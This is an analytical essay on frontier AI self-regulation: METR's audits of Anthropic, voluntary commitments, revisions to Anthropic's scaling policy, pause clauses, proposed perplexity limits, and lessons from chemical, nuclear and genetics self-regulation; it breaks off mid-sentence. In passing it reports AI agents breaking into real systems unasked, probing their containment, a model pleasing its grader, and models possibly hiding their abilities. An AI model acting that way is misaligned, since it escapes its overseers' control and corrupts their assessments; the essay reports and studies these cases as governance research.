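In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger from models that speed up or take over research, including research on AI. This was METR's second review, and it had much more access to Anthropic's private data than before. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

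METR had found a similar mismatch between conclusion and evidence in an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic had not shown this. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

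So far Anthropic's conclusions have held up better than its arguments for them. That is tolerable while models are too weak to do the worst damage and outsiders can confirm this by testing the models. It would be much less tolerable for a model that might be hiding its abilities, because people would then have to rely mostly on the argument.

### How much independence an auditor needs

Auditors now have closer access, but they can't always publish the evidence they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Yudkowsky likewise wanted careful projects to keep such lessons secret. But this secrecy also prevents the public from checking METR's reasoning,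 and METR says that much of the removed evidence could support several interpretations.

The terms have improved in other respects. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that since 15 October six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Some critics consider this kind of audit far too weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that bank supervisors work for a government and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR stays at Anthropic's discretion. Gyges also noted that METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and that it takes no cash from AI companies but accepts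 free use of their models for research. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

METR's record partly answers the charge that it is too friendly. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, including when Anthropic had the right to stop it from doing so. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Campos and colleagues want companies to pause when their safeguards fall short, but METR can only publish its opinion that they should. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, that opinion would have come weeks too late.

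Whether good auditing would be enough also depends on how hard alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks the company could succeed if the main need is careful operations by people who care about safety, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures, but no procedure yet exists for the kind of insight Yudkowsky demanded.

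### Objections that the standards ask too much

AI companies more often complain that detailed commitments would restrict them before anyone knows which commitments make sense. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has defended Anthropic's looser policies as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argues that a responsible company influences the rest of the industry far more if it stays at the frontier, so a rule that slowed only the careful companies could do harm.

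Experience with thresholds gives some support to the argument for flexibility. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have "saturated", meaning that models now score too high for the tests to measure further progress. A company that had tied its thresholds to those tests years in advance would have had to rewrite the thresholds. But a company could replace a test, publish its reasons and keep the same limit on acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. Such wording leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept to any limit.

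Cohere's framework excludes the risk of AI systems acting or copying themselves beyond human control because, in its view, studies of that risk lack mature methods and clear theories of how the harm would happen. Much of the research deserves that criticism. But a company that can't estimate a risk also can't show that it is low, and agents have since broken into real systems without anyone asking them to. Weak evidence is therefore a better reason to keep monitoring a broad range of risks than to stop.

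Cost is a stronger objection for small organisations. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single system can afford an executive risk officer, an internal audit team and hundreds of realistic attacks on each model. A group of five, about the size of many projects in the 2020 census, could not, but few such groups need these measures. If a free model is already better at every dangerous task a group's model can do, a short inability argument, checked by someone outside the group, may be a sufficient safety case until the group's models improve.

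## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary promises

Most of the safety measures experts recommend are still voluntary, so they protect people only while companies choose to maintain them. Companies have promised such measures to the White House, to the governments that met in Seoul in 2024, and to the public in their own safety frameworks.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on risks. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House created no way to check whether the companies kept them.

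In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether 16 companies had kept their promises, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, compared with about half if they had scored at random. The whole team settled the rest and blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

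The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested their models for all the risks the commitments listed.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores average 17%.) Some of the zeros are less worrying than they look, since several signatories largely don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

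### Why undisclosed compliance counted as failure

A company scored zero on an indicator whenever Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, even if it had quietly done what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A security team also has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail. Roughly, then,

score = share of promises kept × share of kept promises that the company documented.

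A company could score 53% by keeping every promise and documenting about half of them, or by keeping two thirds and documenting four fifths of those.

The scoring rule is still reasonable. The companies made their promises in public, and a promise that nobody can check gives the public little assurance. Giving credit for undocumented work would also reward companies for staying silent. The need for secrecy only partly excuses missed points on weight security, because for each of the three measures at least one company had published enough to earn the point. The score is best read as the share of commitments outsiders could confirm.

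Some of the points were also too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average score falls to about 47%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other actions worked against it.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's technical guidance may have helped its members. But the members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which had more money and staff than most of the others for safety work and for writing about it. All six had signed the commitments in the first round, and four of them founded the Forum that same month, so they may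 already have been more willing to keep their commitments.

One indicator also gave companies credit for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and most of the seven companies that met it did so through the Frontier Model Forum. That could account for up to three points of the 34-point gap. Nobody scored the companies before they joined. A much better test would compare Amazon and Meta, before and after they joined in May 2024, with similar companies that did not join.

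The effect of the commitments is also unclear, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they already had good reason to do so for marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

### The Seoul commitments

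The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 made a promise that was easier to check, which was to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set out the level at which the company considered severe risks intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", with no exception for companies whose rivals were careless.

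Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four more joined later. Twelve of the 20 published a framework:

- **Published:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Did not publish:** 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

Several of the 12 published only in the last weeks before the deadline. xAI had just a draft ready for Paris, missed its own three-month target for finishing it, and published the final version in August 2025.

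The total then stopped growing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, still counted frameworks from only Anthropic and 11 others in early 2026. Mistral and Z.ai are the most important absentees because they build strong models. The Future of Life Institute found no framework from either in July 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

A 60% success rate is respectable for a promise without penalties, and the companies that kept it include most of the leading developers. But the promise was only to write a document, and a company could keep it by writing a weak one. The median framework scored only 18% against the standard that Stelling and colleagues applied. No company had yet had to give anything up to keep the harder promise, which was not to build a model it could not make safe.

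### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic made a similar promise before any other company when it published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

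Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The policy implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

Anthropic had already loosened some smaller promises. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of dangerous-capability evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that it had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop.

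None of this looks dangerous by itself, and a careful test three days late is better than a rushed one. Anthropic also reported these changes openly, which few companies do, but it sometimes changed its rules to match its practice.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions, and these are the main differences they found:

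| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic implied that it would pause | Anthropic makes no promise to pause |
| Less careful rivals | Anthropic starts from high standards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from lower standards and raises them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Theft of weights by hostile states | Anthropic promises protection at a higher capability level | Anthropic recommends protection for the whole industry |
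| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | This threshold no longer exists |
| Overall risk | Anthropic publishes no regular assessment | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months |

The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it publicly grades itself. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic promised to try to match any rival's more effective measures if it could do so at a similar cost.

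Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by listing what had worked and what had not. It said the old policy had pushed its staff to develop better safeguards, especially classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It also said that these had proved affordable, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies had built similar classifiers.

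The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade rivals and governments to act. Instead it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models had arrived by the time slower laboratory trials finished.

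Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet its strictest standards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had called the highest of its five security levels for model weights "currently not possible".

The points about ambiguity and slow governments are persuasive, and they fit METR's trouble judging Anthropic's evidence. The point about impossible security is weaker, because the old promise already covered that case. A company that could not protect a dangerous model well enough was not supposed to build it.

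### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise to pause was binding. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and did not correct it. The promise always had an exception, but it was in a footnote, and the opening description quoted above did not mention it. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened the exception to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

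The timing also supports the critics, because Anthropic removed a demanding requirement just as its models were getting close to triggering it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published the policy that removed the threshold. Anthropic had already started writing risk reports on the danger of sabotage by its newest models, so it did not drop the subject entirely.

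As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never trained or released a model when its own rules required a pause. It withdrew its promise to pause before it had to act on it, so "broken" is slightly too strong. But people valued the promise because they expected Anthropic to keep it even when pausing became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before then.

In its defence, Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others went on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research on the strongest models. This argument follows the race model, in which a careless rival makes everyone less safe.

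Whether the argument succeeds depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic carries on, 6% if it pauses and the leading rivals stay careful, and 14% if it pauses and careless rivals take over. Let q be the chance that careless rivals take over. A pause reduces the risk when

6(1 − q) + 14q < 10, or q < 50%.

The harm from falling behind also depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. If its safeguards have mattered less so far than its models' limited capabilities, as METR believes, the 14% should be closer to 10%. At 11%, a pause would reduce the risk unless q was above 80%. The defence is therefore weakest when a company's safety work is least effective. Every frontier developer can also use this defence, since each probably sees itself as one of the careful ones.

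Anthropic concedes in the same document that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but came to prefer it. They thought that Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that retaining the promise and then using its exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They concluded that honesty about a limit is better than a promise the company would not keep. That is a fair judgement about the wording, but it also implies that the best-known pause promise in the industry had been worth much less than it seemed.

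### The policy now in force

Anthropic's current policy is still version 3.4, which took effect in July, according to a page the company last updated on 2 December 2026. The revisions since February have mostly been small. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

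The difference between Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry is clearest for AI that automates research. The current threshold is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automation. Once this threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to finish some ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, and have an outsider review its risk reports. It recommends that the industry go much further, with model weights secure against the strongest plausible attackers and a strong argument that even the chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

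So far Anthropic has kept the smaller promises it made in February. It published another risk report in August, within the six-month limit. In October it completed a roadmap goal about three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by building an automated system that finds ways round its biological-weapons classifiers. The goal was to match or exceed the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Another early goal required Anthropic only to start some research projects. Anthropic chooses its own goals and judges whether it has met them, so a high completion rate means little unless the goals are hard.

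### Pause terms at other leading companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had made their promises depend on what competitors did before Anthropic published version 3.0, so Anthropic's rewrite cannot have caused those clauses.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk stayed above "high" after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

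Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. In its framework of the same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model with a "critical" risk that it could not reduce, but it counted a model as critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique.

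A condition of this kind is understandable for one company but leaves the whole group exposed. Suppose four companies each promise to keep a standard for as long as the other three do, and each has a 10% chance in a given year of dropping it for reasons of its own. The chance that all four still keep it at the end of the year is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

If one company breaks the shared standard, the others are no longer bound by it, so the standard is less reliable than a separate promise from any of the four companies would be. OpenAI's conditions reduce this problem somewhat, because they require a public announcement and limit how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards. By July 2026, Axios was reporting that AI companies were retreating from their safety pledges even as capabilities grew.

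### Slowing down together

Many employees of these companies want a way out of this position. *Pacing the Frontier* said in July 2026 that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

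Dario Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. At the end of November, he described what Anthropic had done. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

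These actions are better evidence of restraint than a clause in a policy, because the company gave something up by taking them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The actions also suggest that a company can slow down alone for a short time without losing its place. But no rule required the delay, and none determines how long the pause on releases will last. Rivals cannot count on Anthropic to do the same next time, which makes it harder for them to slow down in return.

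OpenAI has proposed limits that all the leading companies would share. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported in November that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to use a common measure called perplexity. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described the broader idea of evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

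Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Suppose the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text that has N pieces. Its average error, or loss, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/10 has a loss of about 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. If it improves to 1/8, its loss falls to about 2.08 and its perplexity to 8. Lower numbers mean a better model, so a limit would be a floor. Companies might agree, for instance, not to train below a loss of 2.08 until their monitoring could catch 99% of staged sabotage attempts.

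In a commentary that borrowed OpenAI's title, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies agree on concrete numbers and hard safety tests, but a limit that moves whenever companies decide they are ready would not restrain them much. Whether the proposal works depends on who decides that they are ready, and OpenAI's staff misjudged a warning as recently as June.

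Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, mostly welcomed the idea. Like Pachocki, he had signed the July letter. In his reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

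The most serious concern is about reinforcement learning. Loss depends only on pretraining, so a company that reached the limit could stop pretraining and use its remaining computing power for reinforcement learning. Its model would get better at writing code and doing research while its official loss score stayed the same. In the experiments on OpenAI's o3, the model became more inclined to please its grader during reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone could therefore shift work towards the part of training most likely to produce bad behaviour.

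A combination of measures would be harder to get round. A limit on loss could restrict pretraining, caps on computing power could restrict reinforcement learning, and capability tests could catch progress that both had missed. Someone would still need to verify the companies' figures. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and open to public verification. A loss limit could easily be precise, but verifying it would be much harder because only the company can run its unreleased models unless it gives an auditor access.

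### Which promises lasted

Voluntary safety frameworks have spread quickly among AI companies. Only one company had a framework in September 2023, and within about 18 months 12 had one. Anthropic credits its own example, though governments were pressing for such commitments at the same time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way an example can spread. When new hires told the companies they had turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies almost always became more interested in it.

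Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence while raising their standards. If even the best standards are still far too low, as he believes, the improvement does not justify the faster race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

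Companies have mostly kept promises that required money and staff time, such as publishing frameworks, building classifiers and writing risk reports. They have weakened promises that could make them fall behind competitors, above all the promise to stop. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's decision to delay Astra after the Hugging Face attack are exceptions, though each company chose when to delay and for how long.

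Companies' voluntary frameworks have also become templates for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which now require frontier developers to write such documents. Because companies had already written them, they could hardly object that the task was impossible. But where a law leaves a framework's content largely to the company, a company that weakens its promises also weakens its legal obligations.

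## Self-regulation in other hazardous industries, and the new AI laws

Chemical companies, nuclear power operators and geneticists all tried to regulate themselves long before AI companies did. Their results varied widely, and the differences suggest what backing a voluntary promise needs to reduce risk. Several governments have begun to turn AI companies' promises into law.

### Chemicals: a code of conduct without penalties

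In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careful companies suffered when careless ones had accidents. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

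According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Nobody outside the company had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks are similar in that each company chooses its own thresholds and mostly reports on itself.

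To test the programme, King and Lenox used a federal register of toxic emissions covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by the difference:

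relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

Large plants therefore did not count as dirty just because of their size. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they warn against concluding that the programme did harm, but they also found no sign that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half, but after 1990 the cuts sped up only among companies outside the programme.

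Companies that join a programme may differ from the rest in ways that aren't recorded. If companies with stubborn pollution problems join to get help, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. For instance, political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join without directly affecting emissions at its plant in Louisiana.

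Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly three and a half years of progress. The method would give a wrong estimate if lessons from New Jersey made the Louisiana plant cheaper to clean up. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, found a smaller increase of 7% to 9%, and only in some of its calculations. The size of the increase is uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

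The same two economists found a quite different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. With a second statistical method, the estimated reduction was only 0.66.

A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the fumes. If so, self-regulation works best where companies would themselves lose heavily from an accident. An AI company has good reason to stop its agents from attacking its own systems, but much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would harm other people almost exclusively.

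Responsible Care did reduce the damage that an accident at one chemical company caused to the share prices of the others, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. King worries that such programmes can win more trust from regulators than they deserve. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains that, from 2005, the programme required every member to obtain independent certification. The poor results on pollution predate this requirement.

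### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for stricter federal standards and said the industry should also police itself. Two months later, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how utilities that had each behaved like an "island unto itself" came to see the industry's worst operators as a threat to everyone.

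The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill, and drew on Rees. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other power companies, prepared for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the site. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.

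Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, which the public never saw. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Poor grades also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer looked at INPO's ratings and charged the best sites less. It required the companies it covered to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and no company had ever left.

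The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency with the power to close a plant, backed up this self-regulation. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's inspectors had found the problems years earlier, but inspections and peer pressure did not force a change until the NRC intervened.

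American nuclear plants became more reliable after INPO was founded and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and federal regulation was changing too. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution.

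The nuclear system has also come close to failing. In 2001 NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they prepared an emergency order to close it. The agency had the power to issue the order, but senior officials held back, partly to spare the owner's finances, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. A few months later workers found a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel.

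### Recombinant DNA: safety rules attached to research grants

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one species to another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape and start an epidemic. A committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the danger. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and recommended that most of the work go ahead with suitable containment.

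A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, met the day after the conference to begin turning its conclusions into rules. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the 1976 rules. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to sealed cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. They also required biological containment, the use of microbes that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A safety committee at each university oversaw the work.

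Any institution that took NIH money had to comply with the rules, but companies did not. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject, none of which reached the floor of either chamber. A few cities and states made the rules compulsory for everyone, and in 1980 the NIH set up a way for companies to comply voluntarily. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* instead describes federal agencies compelling private laboratories to follow the rules. Talbot's account is more convincing, since he was a senior NIH official and described the arrangements for companies in detail.

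The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a statute partly because he could revise them quickly. In 1977 a workshop of experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was harmless and that foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and then amended them about every three months.

No epidemic has come from this research, but that is weak evidence that the rules would have contained a dangerous organism, because the organisms most scientists used turned out to be safe. Asilomar is better evidence that researchers will accept a pause and binding rules before anyone has been hurt, at least when their funder is involved and the pause is short.

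### What separated success from failure

A company has a financial reason to skimp on safety when

S > d × F,

where S is what it saves, d is the chance that someone finds out, and F is what it then loses. Responsible Care gave outsiders little means of finding out and imposed no penalty, so the right-hand side was close to zero. INPO's inspections raised d, and the insurer, the other executives and the NRC raised F. The formula leaves out conscience and pride, which matter in all these professions, but it shows why inspection without penalties, or penalties without inspection, would achieve little.

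King draws a similar conclusion from his wider research, writing in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside the industry and on impartial checks. The table compares the three cases with frontier AI.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | NIH guidelines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
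| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Peer teams visited every two years | Local safety committees reviewed experiments | Some companies invite outside reviewers |
| Sanctions | None in practice | Higher premiums, pressure from other executives, shutdown | Loss of NIH funding | Mostly bad publicity, and modest fines under new laws |
| Shared fate | A common reputation | An accident anywhere threatened every operator | Scientists feared restrictive laws | Partial, because a rival's accident may also win a company customers |
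| A state that can step in | Regulators did not enforce the codes | The NRC could close a plant | The NIH controlled grants | No American agency licenses frontier models |

### How far the comparison reaches

An accident at one AI company affects the others to some extent. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records, and several companies have since called for a slower pace. The accidents of 2026 could prompt AI companies to regulate themselves, as Three Mile Island did for the nuclear power industry, because they were alarming and public but did little lasting damage. However, an industry can learn from a disaster only if it survives, and in the worst AI scenarios nobody would be able to set up a self-regulatory body afterwards.

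A shared fate is also not enough by itself to stop companies from racing. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies share one and still race.

Peer inspection would be harder to arrange in AI than in nuclear power. King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between the utilities, so an engineer on loan from one utility gave away little by helping another. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things very valuable to Anthropic. The specialists whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were lukewarm about peer inspection. When the National Commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling, Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal agency regulating such drilling, warned that oil companies might be reluctant to let inspections reveal their confidential technology to competitors. The Commission added that oil executives would need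 assurances that joint safety work would not expose them to antitrust claims. Independent inspectors such as METR avoid some of these problems, but no insurer or regulator backs them.

AI auditors also have less technical knowledge to rely on than INPO's inspectors, who knew how a well-run reactor should behave and saw a small number of designs at fixed sites. Auditors have no comparable theory of how a model should work inside, and the model may be obsolete before their next visit two years later. Containment is also harder, because OpenAI's agents did something close to searching for flaws in their containment, which a weakened bacterium in a laboratory does not do.

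Government funding gives the state less influence over frontier AI than it did over genetics, because the leading AI companies raise their money privately. But a public body that gives university researchers money or computing time could still require a containment plan for risky experiments, as the NIH did in genetics. CalCompute, a public computing service that California is planning, would be an obvious place to try this.

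### What the new laws require

California enacted the first of the new American laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations or have begun to. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which the National Law Review defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. If a chip sustains 400 trillion calculations a second, 10,000 of them would need

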